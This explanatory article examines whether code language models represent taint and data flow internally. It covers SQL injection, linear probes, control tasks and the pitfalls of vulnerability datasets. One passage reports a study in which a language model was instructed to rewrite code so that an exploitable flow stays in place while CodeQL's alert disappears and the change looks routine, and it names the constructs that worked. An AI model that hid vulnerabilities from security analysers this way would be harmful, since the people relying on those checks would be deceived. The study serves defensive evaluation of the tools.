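# Do code language models track data flow and taint internally? The evidence and how it is tested

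## Taint analysis, and what it would mean for a model to track taint

Taint analysis is a computer security technique that checks whether data an outsider controls can reach an operation where it can do harm, such as a database command, without first being made safe. Conventional tools do this by applying explicit rules to the program, statement by statement. Code language models have no such rules built in, but they can also flag the flaws that taint analysis finds. A model might do so because it has followed the data through the program or because the code resembles code that people have called dangerous, and its answer alone rarely shows which.

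### Four lines of Python

This fragment takes a name from a web request and looks it up in a database:

```python
name = request.args["name"]                           # 1
key = name                                            # 2
query = f"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '{key}'"   # 3
cursor.execute(query)                                 # 4
```

Line 1 is the *source*, where untrusted input enters the program. Whoever sends the request controls `name`, so `name` is *tainted*, meaning that an untrusted party can influence its value. Line 2 copies that value, so `key` is tainted too. Line 3 uses an f-string, which inserts a variable's value into text. The user controls only part of the resulting string, but that is enough to taint `query`. Line 4 sends `query` to the database to run. This is the *sink*, an operation that is dangerous if it receives tainted data.

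If the user sends `x' OR 'a'='a`, the quotation mark after the x closes the one in line 3 early, the condition becomes true for every row, and the database returns the whole table. This is SQL injection, number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of software flaw types that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. *CWE-89* defines the flaw as building an SQL command from externally influenced input without properly neutralising the characters that could change the command. The fragment has no *sanitizer*, an operation that neutralises such characters and so makes tainted data safe for a given sink.

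`name` carries the taint from line 1 to line 2, `key` carries it from line 2 to line 3, and `query` carries it from line 3 to line 4. Each of these links is a *data-flow edge*, which runs from where a program assigns a value to a place where it uses that value. *GraphCodeBERT* (2020), which describes a code model trained on such edges, writes an edge as $\langle v_i, v_j\rangle$, meaning that the value of variable $j$ comes from variable $i$.

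A value is tainted only if some path of edges leads to it from a source with no sanitizer on the way. If line 1 read the name from the program's own configuration file, all three edges would remain but nothing would be tainted. Evidence that a model represents individual edges therefore supports only one part of taint tracking, and the model could lack the rest.

Now insert one line between lines 2 and 3:

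```python
key = "guest"
```

`name` is still tainted, but `key` no longer is, because the new line overwrites the tainted value. The edge into line 3 now starts at the new line. The program is safe, although it still contains all of the original code, including the f-string that builds the SQL and the call that runs it. If the new line were moved below line 3, the program would be vulnerable again, even though its lines would be the same. Compilers often handle this by giving each assignment a separate name, such as `key_1` and `key_2`. *Unveiling the Power of Intermediate Representations for Static Analysis* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes this as static single assignment form, in which each name is assigned only once, so each use leads directly to its definition. Ordinary source code can reuse names, so a language model has to work out which assignment each use of `key` refers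 to.

The standard repair for SQL injection looks different. It leaves the taint alone and changes where the value goes:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?"          # 3
cursor.execute(query, (key,))                         # 4
```

Here `key` is tainted and reaches `execute`, but as the second argument, which the database library treats as a value to compare against, never as part of the command. The SQL text itself is a constant. Strictly speaking, only the first argument of `execute` is the sink. In *gh-95271*, a change to the documentation of Python's sqlite3 module, Aasland, Gerlach and Melotti (2022) tell programmers to always bind values with placeholders like this.

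Safe and unsafe code can look almost the same. *SQL query built from user-controlled sources*, a help page for GitHub's code-analysis tool CodeQL, shows three similar database calls. The first inserts the user name into the SQL text with the `%` operator and is vulnerable. The second replaces the `%` with a comma, which makes the user name a separate argument, and is safe. The third adds quotation marks around the placeholder in the second call, which makes it vulnerable again because most database libraries add their own quotation marks.

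### The propagation rule

Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley, in *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis*, set out the rules formally for a small programming language, for an analysis that runs alongside the executing program. Every value carries a label, T for tainted or F for untainted. With $\tau(e)$ for the label of an expression $e$, and a sanitizer rule added at the end, the rules come to this:

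$$\tau(\text{source}) = T, \qquad \tau(\text{constant}) = F$$

$$\tau(e_1 \circ e_2) = \tau(e_1) \lor \tau(e_2)$$

$$x := e \quad\Rightarrow\quad \tau(x) \leftarrow \tau(e)$$

$$\tau(s(e)) = F \quad \text{if } s \text{ is a sanitizer suited to the sink in question}$$

The sign $\circ$ stands for any operation with two operands and $\lor$ for "or", so a result is tainted if either operand is. Assignment replaces the variable's previous label, so `key = "guest"` clears the taint from `key`. The analysis raises an alarm if a sink receives a value labeled T.

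Taint tracking differs from plain data-flow analysis on the second of these lines. GitHub's *About data flow analysis* explains that, for the statement `y = x + 1`, a plain analysis follows `x` but not `y`, because the addition produces a different value. Taint tracking also follows `y`, because whoever controls `x` still influences `y`. The f-string in line 3 is the same kind of step.

The basic policy that Schwartz and colleagues describe has no sanitizer rule, and they treat when to remove taint as a separate problem. The rule is awkward partly because whether a value is clean depends on the sink. Converting a request field to an integer makes it harmless inside an SQL string, because no integer contains a quotation mark, but the attacker still chooses the integer, so it may be unsafe at another sink. A single taint bit per value can't record that difference, so a careful analysis needs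 one label per kind of sink.

Even without sanitizers, the rules are only an approximation. For example, the exclusive-or of a user-supplied number with itself is always zero, but the rules still label it tainted. Schwartz and colleagues call this kind of error overtainting, and a missed flow undertainting.

### Branches, function calls and aliases

Suppose the line `key = "guest"` runs only when `name` is empty. One path leaves `key` tainted and the other doesn't. A tool that analyses the code without running it must allow for both, so after the branch it labels `key` T if either path would. A check can also act as a sanitizer. If a program checks that `name` is on a list of permitted names, `name` is safe on the branch where the check succeeds.

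A branch can let an input influence a variable without copying any data into it. In an example from Schwartz and colleagues, a program reads an input and sets `y` to 1 only if that input equals 1. The input affects `y`, but no data-flow edge runs from one to the other. Analyses differ on whether such implicit flows count as taint. *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models* (Kishor, Nicolet and Dodds, 2026) excludes them. Anyone who tests a language model on branching code must also decide whether to count them, because the correct answer depends on that choice.

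Taint enters a function through its arguments and leaves through its return value. If the tool can't see the function's code, as with many libraries, it relies on a hand-written summary of what flows where. In *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert*, Cao, Ding and Xu (2026) tested how easily rewriting code can hide a flow from CodeQL. They took 172 flows that CodeQL detects in real JavaScript packages and had a language model rewrite one function along each flow. They told the model to keep the flaw, make the change look like routine maintenance, and remove the alert. Within three attempts, the alert disappeared for 26.2% of the flows while the flaw remained. One rewrite built a shell command with `join(' | ')` instead of string concatenation, which CodeQL missed because its command-injection query covers `join` only when the separator is a single space. When the same model was asked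 to refactor the same functions with no mention of an alert, no alerts disappeared, so CodeQL is less fragile under ordinary editing than the 26.2% might suggest. Still, researchers who use such a tool's verdicts as the correct answers when testing a language model will mislabel the flows the tool misses.

Aliases are two names for one object. If `a` is a list and the program runs `b = a`, then `b.append(name)` also puts the tainted `name` into `a`, even though that line doesn't mention `a`. When a program writes tainted data to an object's field, the rule Kishor and colleagues use spreads the taint to everything that *may* refer to the same memory. This is safer for a security tool than missing tainted data, but the tool will sometimes mark untainted data as tainted.

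### Where a transformer could hold a taint label

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or symbols; `key` and `=` might each be one. For every token position it keeps a vector, typically of some thousands of numbers, which researchers call the *residual stream*. The model is a stack of layers, and each layer reads these vectors and adds something to them. In simplified form, for position $i$ and layer $\ell$:

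$$h_i^{(\ell+1)} = h_i^{(\ell)} + \text{attention}_i^{(\ell)} + \text{MLP}_i^{(\ell)}$$

The MLP is a small network that works on each position separately. Attention moves information between positions by adding a weighted mix of information from other positions to the vector at position $i$. In models that generate text, those other positions are always earlier ones.

At the model's lowest layer, the vector for `key` in the f-string on line 3 holds little beyond the token's identity, which is the same in the vulnerable program and in the one that overwrites `key` with a constant. Attention has to bring in any information about taint from other positions. It could do this in steps, from line 1 to line 2 in one layer and from line 2 to line 3 in a later one, or by some shortcut that resembles no textbook algorithm. Either way, if a model tracks taint internally, some vector at some position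 and layer would differ depending on whether `key` is tainted, and would differ in the same way across many programs.

A model that tracks taint needn't represent it at the variable's token, though. It might work out whether the variable is tainted only when a question follows the program, by attending from the last token back to the code. An experimenter who looked for taint at `key` would then find nothing, and would be wrong to conclude that the model doesn't track it.

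### Linear probes and AUROC

The usual instrument for such a search is a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations while the model itself stays frozen. A linear probe for taint computes

$$P(\text{tainted} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is the vector at a chosen position and layer. Researchers train the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ on programs whose taint state they know, then test the probe on programs that were not in the training set. The weights $w$ define a direction, and the probe measures how far $h$ lies along it. Researchers keep the probe this simple because a powerful classifier could perform part of the taint analysis itself, using other information in the vector, and they would wrongly attribute that analysis to the language model. If the probe predicts well, the taint state is *decodable*,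 meaning that it can be recovered from the vector, whether or not the model uses it. The method developed in the study of natural language. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes early work that tested whether syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length could be extracted from a layer.

Many studies report a probe's success as *AUROC*, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one (ties count half):

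$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(h^+) > s(h^-)\big), \qquad s(h) = w \cdot h + b$$

Suppose a probe gives three tainted variables scores of 2.1, 0.9 and 0.2, and two untainted ones scores of 0.5 and −1.0. Of the six pairs of a tainted and an untainted variable, the probe scores the tainted one higher in five, all except the pair with scores 0.2 and 0.5. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC is more useful than accuracy when one class is rare. If 95% of the variables in a test set are untainted, a probe that labels every variable untainted has an accuracy of 95% but an AUROC of 0.5.

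AUROC doesn't show which property the probe uses. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can reach high performance by memorising word identities, so researchers also run control tasks, in which they train the same probe on arbitrary labels.

### Answering correctly, decodable, used

"The model tracks taint" can describe three different findings, none of which implies the next. The first is that the model answers questions about taint correctly. The second is that the taint state can be decoded from the model's activations. The third and most demanding is that the model uses the taint state, so that changing it inside the model changes the output.

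A model that answers "vulnerable" whenever an f-string containing SQL appears near a call to `execute` would get full marks on a test set where all such programs are vulnerable, even if nothing inside it corresponds to the label of `key`. A probe on the model's final vector can still recover its yes or no answer, because the model's last step is itself a linear readout of that vector. But that answer only indicates whether such an f-string is near the call. The model would wrongly label the program that overwrites `key` with a constant as vulnerable.

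Good performance by a probe $g$ doesn't show that the original model $f$ uses the information $g$ decodes. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes this as a disconnect between the probe and the model. Some studies in that review conclude that probes can identify features the model uses, while others find that they don't always do so. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that probes should be used only to generate hypotheses, which then need confirmation, for instance by intervening on the model.

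*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this gap with an experiment close to the four-line program. Its prompts assign a value to one key, continue with hundreds of filler tokens, assign a different value to a second key, and then ask for the first key's value. Small models often named the wrong value. When Qwen2.5-3B (a model of three billion parameters) failed in this way with 256 filler tokens, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right value 74% of the time, against about 2% for guessing. So in most of these failures the correct binding was decodable but did not determine the output. The models were small and the prompts synthetic, so the same figures shouldn't be expected for real code, but one clear case is enough to show that this can happen. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports a similar mismatch between a probe and the model's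 yes-or-no answer, both taken from a single run, on questions about which of two events causes the other.

A model can also use information that probes barely detect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, probes found little information about the count at the objects' positions, but replacing the activations there flipped the prediction. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the activations at those positions, but replacing them no longer affected the prediction. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores something. The standard test of whether a model uses information is activation patching, which replaces activations from one run with those from another.

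A model could use an accurate taint label and still answer incorrectly because it mistakes an ineffective filter for a sanitizer. MITRE describes one such filter, a list of permitted characters for surnames that includes apostrophes and hyphens, both of which can alter an SQL command.

### Tracking a flow, recognising a flaw type, judging code vulnerable

Data sets of flawed code usually come with labels such as "vulnerable" or "CWE-89", but predicting those labels correctly does not by itself show that a model tracks taint.

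Recognising a type of flaw takes much less than tracking taint. Code with an SQL injection flaw has recognisable surface features, such as SQL keywords, string building and a database call, and some working tools rely on little more than features like these. The scanner njsscan, which Cao and colleagues used for comparison, matches syntactic patterns around dangerous functions and doesn't reconstruct any path from source to sink. CodeQL does look for such a path. When a user asked in its issue tracker why it had not flagged code that builds an injectable-looking string, GitHub replied that the string is a vulnerability only if user-controlled data enters it and it reaches a place where the program executes it.

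Whether code counts as vulnerable can depend on matters outside the data flow being analyzed. In one MITRE example, a PHP page fetches a message using an identifier from the user's cookie. Converting the identifier to an integer removes the SQL injection. But if users have separate mailboxes, the page may still need to check that the message belongs to the person requesting it. Without that check, anyone can read other people's mail by changing the number, and the code is vulnerable under another CWE entry.

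| Program | Does tainted data reach the SQL text in dangerous form? | Does the code look like SQL injection? | Is it vulnerable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original four lines | yes | yes | yes |
| `key = "guest"` before the f-string | no | yes | no |
| `key = "guest"` after the f-string | yes | yes | yes |
| Placeholder query | no | hardly | no |
| Message page with integer conversion | no | yes | yes, if it lacks the ownership check |

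The three columns agree for the original program and the placeholder version, so a model or probe that gets both right could be responding to any of the three properties.

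## Surface cues that imitate data-flow tracking, and how to rule them out

The original four lines and the placeholder version differ in syntax as well as data flow. The original builds its SQL with an f-string and the placeholder version contains a question mark, so a classifier can tell them apart just by checking for an f-string near `execute`. Data sets of real code are full of accidental differences like this. A test for taint tracking therefore needs programs on which each of these cues gives the wrong answer.

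### Cues that work without following any flow

Names are the most obvious cue. Programmers give variables names like `user_input` to show where their values came from, so a model can often guess taint from the name. Renaming a variable is a *semantics-preserving rewrite*, a change to a program's text that leaves its behaviour the same. *Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features* (2026) tested small vulnerability detectors on programs with renamed identifiers, after training them on the original names. On a random split, renaming made the detectors worse at ranking vulnerable functions above safe ones. When the detectors were trained on one project (FFmpeg) and tested on another (QEMU), renaming made the ranking slightly better. Names apparently helped on familiar code and misled the detectors a little on unfamiliar code.

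Another cue is that a source and a sink merely occur together:

```python
name = request.args["name"]
cursor.execute("SELECT COUNT(*) FROM users")
```

A program can contain both a source and a sink without any data flowing between them. But if most vulnerable programs in a data set contain both, and most safe ones lack at least one, a model can tell most of them apart by counting words, without tracking data flow. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) tested this by training a standard classifier on word counts alone, with no information about word order or code structure. It scored the classifier by F1, which combines the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable with the share of vulnerable functions that are flagged. F1 was 86% on the BigVul data set, where the best published model reached 96%, and 62% on Devign, where the best reached 68%. On a third data set, DiverseVul, it was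 11%. Because word counts are much more useful on some data sets than others, anyone who builds a new one has to measure how well they work there.

A sanitizer may be present but applied to the wrong variable. Let `escape` stand for a function that neutralises quotation marks for this database:

```python
a = escape(a)
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + b + "'")
```

If `b` holds the request field, this code is still vulnerable to SQL injection. A model that treats any call to `escape` as a sign of safety will wrongly classify it as safe.

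Distance is easier to overlook. Suppose an experimenter makes safe programs by overwriting the tainted variable just before the query, as `key = "guest"` did in the earlier example. In the resulting data, a constant assigned right above the database call means "safe", and a classifier can learn that without checking which variable received the constant. It would then fail here:

```python
b = "guest"
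cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + a + "'")
```

Closeness between tokens can also mislead researchers who look for program structure in a model's attention. *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* (Anand, Verma and colleagues, 2024) found that earlier work had kept only attention values above 0.3, which discards more than 99.5% of them. At that threshold, the attention heads that seemed to match the code's syntax most precisely were often just attending to the next token. Adjacent tokens are nearly always syntactically related, so these heads scored well without reflecting any more complicated structure.

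Length matters because repairs usually add code. *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues, 2025) found that a classifier trained only on classic code metrics, which are simple measurements of size and complexity, detected vulnerabilities about as well as state-of-the-art language models. Changing the value of a metric also tended to shift the language models' predictions by a corresponding amount, so the similar scores aren't just a coincidence.

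Project style predicts the label when some projects contribute mostly vulnerable functions and others mostly safe ones. A classifier can then learn to label functions by recognising the project from its naming conventions or logging functions, without detecting the flaw.

Finally, a repair leaves traces. Many repairs add a check, so a classifier trained on code before and after repair may learn that an extra check means "repaired". This program has one:

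```python
if not name: abort(400)
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
```

The check rejects only empty names, and an attacker's string passes straight through.

### Four programs with nothing to count

The experimenter can remove most of these cues at once by building the programs instead of collecting them. Start with this one:

```python
a = request.args["name"]
b = "guest"
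query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + a + "'"
cursor.execute(query)
```

There are two choices to make. The right-hand sides of the first two lines can stay as they are or change places, and the query can use `a` or `b`. This gives four programs:

| `a` receives | `b` receives | The query uses | Does tainted data reach the sink? |
|---|---|---|---|
| request field | `"guest"` | `a` | yes |
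| request field | `"guest"` | `b` | no |
| `"guest"` | request field | `a` | no |
| `"guest"` | request field | `b` | yes |

All four programs have the same length, source, sink and string building. The request field is on line 1 in one vulnerable program and one safe one, and on line 2 in the other two, so its distance from the sink doesn't distinguish vulnerable programs from safe ones either.

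Let $s = 1$ if `a` receives the request field and $s = -1$ if `b` does. Let $u = 1$ if the query uses `a` and $u = -1$ if it uses `b`. The program is vulnerable exactly when $s = u$, so the label is the negated exclusive-or of the two choices. Neither choice alone gives any information about the label.

Now take a linear classifier that sees only how often each token, and each pair of adjacent tokens, occurs. The pair "plus sign, `a`" depends on $u$. The pair "equals sign, `request`" occurs once in every program. The pairs around the line breaks can depend on $s$. No single token or adjacent pair depends on both choices, because the assignments and the use of the variable are too far apart. The classifier's score therefore has the form

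$$\text{score} = c + Fs + Gu$$

for some numbers $c$, $F$ and $G$. The vulnerable programs score $c + F + G$ and $c - F - G$, and the safe ones score $c + F - G$ and $c - F + G$. Both classes lie symmetrically around $c$, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5 whatever weights the classifier has. Logistic regression trained on equal numbers of the four programs does best with $F = G = 0$. It gives every program a probability of one half, and its accuracy is 50%. The same holds for longer runs of tokens, until a single run is long enough to cover both an assignment and the use on line 3.

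With a well-placed threshold, a linear rule can classify three of the four programs correctly, for instance by labeling only the first one vulnerable. An accuracy of 75% on this design is therefore not evidence of data-flow tracking, and AUROC is the safer measure.

### What a successful probe would add

Suppose a linear probe on the vectors at a middle layer separates the vulnerable programs from the safe ones in a held-out set. No weighted sum of token counts could do that, so somewhere below that layer the network must have combined the two choices into something that depends on whether they agree. The natural explanation is that attention connected the variable in the query to its assignment and carried over information about the assigned value.

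A probe that distinguishes queries built from untrusted input from those built from the constant "guest" would not by itself show that the network tracks taint. The network might only represent that the variable in the query equals "guest", which requires a data-flow edge but no representation of an untrusted source. To test for taint specifically, the experimenter can replace the constant with a value from the program's own settings, `settings["name"]`, and test the probe on sources absent from its training data.

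Combining the two choices also doesn't require any training on code. The MLP in each layer applies a simple nonlinear function to mixtures of its inputs. In many networks this resembles $\max(0, z)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Two such units are enough to compute the label:

$$\max(0,\, s+u) + \max(0,\, -s-u) = |s+u|$$

This is 2 when $s$ and $u$ agree and 0 when they don't. A large network with random weights has thousands of units, each with its own random mixture, and its attention also moves information between positions. A linear probe may be able to assemble the label from these mixtures. The experimenter therefore needs an untrained network of the same shape as a baseline, with the same tokens, probe and data split. Only the trained network's advantage over this baseline can come from what the model learned.

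A probe can score almost as well on untrained layers as on trained ones. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained linear probes to read each word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model. The probe on ELMo's second layer was right for 96.6% of words. When they kept ELMo's trained word vectors but replaced the layers that combine words in context with untrained ones, the probe was right for 96.3%.

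*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* describes a closer test for exclusive-or, using statements about cities that began with "Alice:" or "Bob:", half of which contained "not". Linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B could detect the exclusive-or of these two features almost perfectly. With the model's weights shuffled, probes could still detect each feature separately but did no better than 75% on the exclusive-or, which a linear rule can achieve from the two features alone.

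So random weights don't always supply the combination, and a trained model can beat the baseline. But the model represented whether "Alice" and "not" occurred together even though it had no apparent use for that information. One commenter suggested interference, in which the network computes each feature slightly differently when the other is present and a probe can detect the difference. Another tried a similar test on a different model and reached at most 75%, so the effect may not be universal. It's still a serious problem for the four-program design, because a trained model might represent the combination of $s$ and $u$ as a by-product.

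As an additional control, the experimenter could start each program with a comment containing either "Alice" or "Bob", then train a second probe to predict the exclusive-or of that name and $u$. If the second probe predicts this meaningless combination as accurately as the first predicts taint, the first probe's accuracy is very little evidence that the model tracks taint.

### Neutral names and a decoy sanitizer

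The names `a` and `b` are neutral, but a probe could still learn something specific to them. It's better to draw two new names from a list of ordinary words for each set of four programs, and to use each name in both roles.

Including a sanitizer adds a third choice, because the line inserted before the query can be either `a = escape(a)` or `b = escape(b)`. This gives eight programs, all containing a sanitizer. A program is vulnerable only if the query uses the variable with the request field and the sanitizer is applied to the other variable, which is true of two of the eight.

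Token counts still fail to distinguish the two classes. If line breaks count as tokens, the score is now a sum of three contributions, one for each choice. Swapping `a` and `b` throughout reverses all three choices but doesn't change whether the program is safe, so the scores of both classes are again symmetric around the same centre and the AUROC is still 0.5.

A probe that follows the assignments but ignores the sanitizer scores higher. It gives a high score to all four programs in which the query uses the request field, two of which are safe. Its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83, which could easily be mistaken for good but imperfect taint tracking. Testing the probe on only those four programs shows whether the model accounts for the sanitizer. Their safety depends on whether the query uses the sanitized variable, so the AUROC of a probe that ignores the sanitizer falls to 0.5.

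### Control tasks and selectivity

In collected code, names repeat and the examples aren't balanced, so a probe can succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks measure how much a probe can memorise.

They gave every distinct word a random part of speech, drawn from the 45 that the real task used, and kept it fixed wherever the word occurred. One word might always count as a verb and another always as a number. These assignments are arbitrary, so they expected the language model to contain no information about them, and the probe could learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is the difference between the two scores:

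$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP scores a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real task, but it can also memorise almost all of the random tags, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting it to 10 hidden units reduced its capacity to memorise with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of the probe during training and was the most common way to constrain probes, didn't reliably help.

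Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first (26.0) than on the second (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that the probe used it as a shortcut. On the untrained version, selectivity was only 20.6, even though the probe was nearly as accurate there as on the second layer.

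Their other task is closer to data flow because it also connects pairs of positions. For each word, a probe had to find the word it depends on grammatically. In the control version, each distinct word was assigned one target, either itself, the first word or the last word, and kept it in every sentence. An MLP scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, so its selectivity was negative. A probe that takes in two vectors at once has more room to memorise.

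The obvious control task for taint gives each variable name a random label, "tainted" or "untainted", that stays the same in every program. On collected code, the probe's accuracy on this task shows how well it could do by memorizing names. The task is less useful for the four-program design, where memorizing names can't help because each name is tainted half the time.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the control task for not resembling language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best solution is pure memorisation. The objection also applies to code, where `key` may be tainted in one function and not in another. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that selectivity can rank probes misleadingly. Its method, which gets the language model itself to produce the part of speech, scored 74% on the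 random tags and so looked like the least selective method tested, but other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can learn a random task, since the pretrained model may help. Low selectivity therefore suggests that a probe has memorised, but doesn't prove it.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) uses randomised labels as one control and, as a second, replaces the probe's direction with random ones to see how well an arbitrary direction would do. In its results, the two controls differed more in the spread of their scores than in their averages. A single control run may be unusually high or low, so an experimenter should repeat a control many times and check how far the real score lies outside the spread of control scores.

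A probe can also be too simple. Anand and colleagues grouped vectors by the data-flow relation between pairs of variables, without training a classifier. For most models, this took more groups than there were relations. They conclude that the information isn't stored linearly and that a linear probe can miss it. A sensible compromise is to report both a linear probe and a small MLP, each with its control.

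### Splits by pair and by project

Probes need separate training and test programs, and a random split is often the wrong way to get them. The four-program design shows this in an extreme form. Suppose three of the four programs land in the training set and the fourth in the test set. A token-count classifier can fit the three perfectly, but the scores then force it to get the fourth wrong:

$$\text{score}_4 = \text{score}_2 + \text{score}_3 - \text{score}_1$$

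Program 1 is above the threshold and programs 2 and 3 are below it, so program 4 ends up below it too, although it is vulnerable. The resulting test accuracy of 0% is clearly an effect of the split. Similarly, some probes in the experiments on exclusive-or scored well under 50%, which the experimenter attributed to a small data set in which train and test weren't independent. If the training part happened to contain too many true statements about India, the test part had too few. All versions of one program should therefore go to the same side of the split.

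With collected code, careless splits more often make results look too good. *JavaVulBench* (2026) compared a random split of Java functions with one that kept all functions from a project on the same side. F1 fell from 0.446 to 0.298 for UniXcoder and from 0.343 to 0.256 for GraphCodeBERT. CodeBERT's F1 fell to zero because the model classified every function as safe at the default threshold of 0.5. The zero exaggerates the decline, since F1 doesn't measure whether the model still ranked vulnerable functions above safe ones.

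*Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens, 2026) uses 8,065 pairs of C and C++ functions, each with a vulnerable version and its repair, and keeps each pair together in either the training or the test data. The data set excludes unrelated safe code because it lets a model succeed by using identifiers and coding style. One test group comes from projects absent from training, another contains only flaws disclosed in 2024, and a third contains kinds of repair that the models haven't seen. Accuracy dropped by more than 35 percentage points as test programs became less like the training data, and unfamiliar projects reduced it most.

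They cut functions longer than 1,500 characters down to the changed lines plus up to eight lines of context, to keep the flaw within the 512 tokens that one of the models can read. This suits the memory errors they study but would be risky in a study of taint. For SQL injection, the source could be twenty lines above the sink, and without it nobody could tell whether the data was tainted.

Paired tests also need a score that a model can't raise by flagging more functions at random. Suppose a model flags each function with probability $p$ without looking at it. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, point out that it flags the vulnerable version and clears the repaired one with probability $p(1-p)$, and does the reverse equally often. The difference between the two rates is therefore zero for every $p$. By contrast, a model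 that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.67 on balanced data. For 37 of the 68 models they tested, the difference between the two rates was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### Taking out length

The cleanest way to rule out length as a cue is to compare only programs of equal length. Cichoń and Dmitruk used pairs matched on length, which reduced a length-only classifier to chance (0.5). A classifier based on word counts still ranked 64% of the pairs correctly, so matching on length leaves other cues in place.

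If too few programs match, researchers can regress length out. They fit a line that predicts each component of the vector $h$ from the program's length $\ell$ and keep only what the line doesn't explain:

$$h' = h - (\hat{\alpha} + \hat{\beta}\,\ell)$$

They estimate $\hat\alpha$ and $\hat\beta$ on the training programs alone, then train the probe on $h'$. This correction removes only the part of the vector that varies linearly with length, so a probe could still use a component that jumps once a program exceeds 50 lines. It can also remove too much. If most safe programs are longer because they contain a sanitizer, the correction will also remove some of the model's information about the sanitizer. The four-program design avoids both problems.

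### When the labels are wrong

All of these controls depend on correct labels. Labels for collected code often come from a static analyser such as CodeQL or from the history of code fixes, and both sources produce systematic errors.

The CodeQL study by Cao and colleagues gives the most detailed picture of where an analyser goes wrong. It used 172 real flows whose sources and sinks people had marked by hand. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to rewrite the code to hide each flow, and saw CodeQL's alert but not its rules. One author checked all 514 valid attempts, and a second rechecked every apparent success and a tenth of the rest. They traced the data but didn't build working attacks. In 70 attempts (13.6%), the alert disappeared while tainted data still reached the sink. Together, these attempts hid 26.2% of the flows from CodeQL.

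For each of the 70, they then restored one construct at a time until the alert came back, which showed where CodeQL had lost the taint. In 64 cases, CodeQL had a summary of the library function, but the summary was incomplete. JavaScript's `new URL(...)` accounted for 43 of these. CodeQL carries taint from its input to the query part of the resulting address but not to the path, while for the older function `url.parse` it carries taint to every part. Only 3 cases came from library functions with no summary, a well-known cause of missed flows, and the last 3 were failures of the core analysis. Rewrites that used only language features almost never hid a flow. For example, passing the value through extra variables hid none in 45 attempts.

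Those rewrites were deliberate, so the detection rate for known vulnerabilities is a better guide to how many labels are wrong in an ordinary data set. According to earlier work that Cao and colleagues cite, the three best tools together detect only 57.6% of the known vulnerabilities in the collection these flows came from. Combining tools doesn't solve the problem either, since 32 of the 43 successful rewrites that Cao and colleagues could test on ODGen, a separately built taint analyser, also hid the flaw from it.

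Missed flows lower the score of even a perfect probe. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the programs labelled safe are really vulnerable, and a probe ranks every program perfectly by its true state, it will score them no differently from the other vulnerable programs, and its measured AUROC will be

$$1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

With 10% mislabelled, a perfect probe scores 0.95. Training on such labels is worse than testing on them, because the errors cluster at particular library functions. A probe could be rewarded for learning CodeQL's mistakes, such as treating `new URL` as "safe".

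Labels from repair histories have other faults. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite an audit that found 20 to 71% of the labels in such data sets were inaccurate, and another that found many functions were vulnerable only because of how other code calls them. In their own set of 5,705 pairs, running the program confirmed the flaws in 1,541, and the labels for the rest rely on the repair history.

Kishor and colleagues partly solve this problem for library calls by having a language model summarise what flows where, then using a separate algorithm to try to prove that the summary omits no flow. On 97 summaries for six large Go programs, the proof succeeded for 93% of the methods covered. The proof assumes that the program avoids certain features, such as unsafe memory operations. It rules out only missed flows, so a proven summary can still mark clean data as tainted. Experimenters who generate programs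 like the four above don't need an analyser, because they know each label from how they built the program.

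## What models answer when asked about data flow

The most direct test is to show a model a program and ask where the data goes. This requires no access to activations, so researchers can use it on large commercial models they cannot probe.

### Yes or no, the path, and the complete list

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2025) built the CoRe benchmark from 180 functions, 60 each in C/C++, Java and Python. The functions come from collections of competition programs. Each is 21 to 100 lines long and calls only library functions, so every dependency lies within it.

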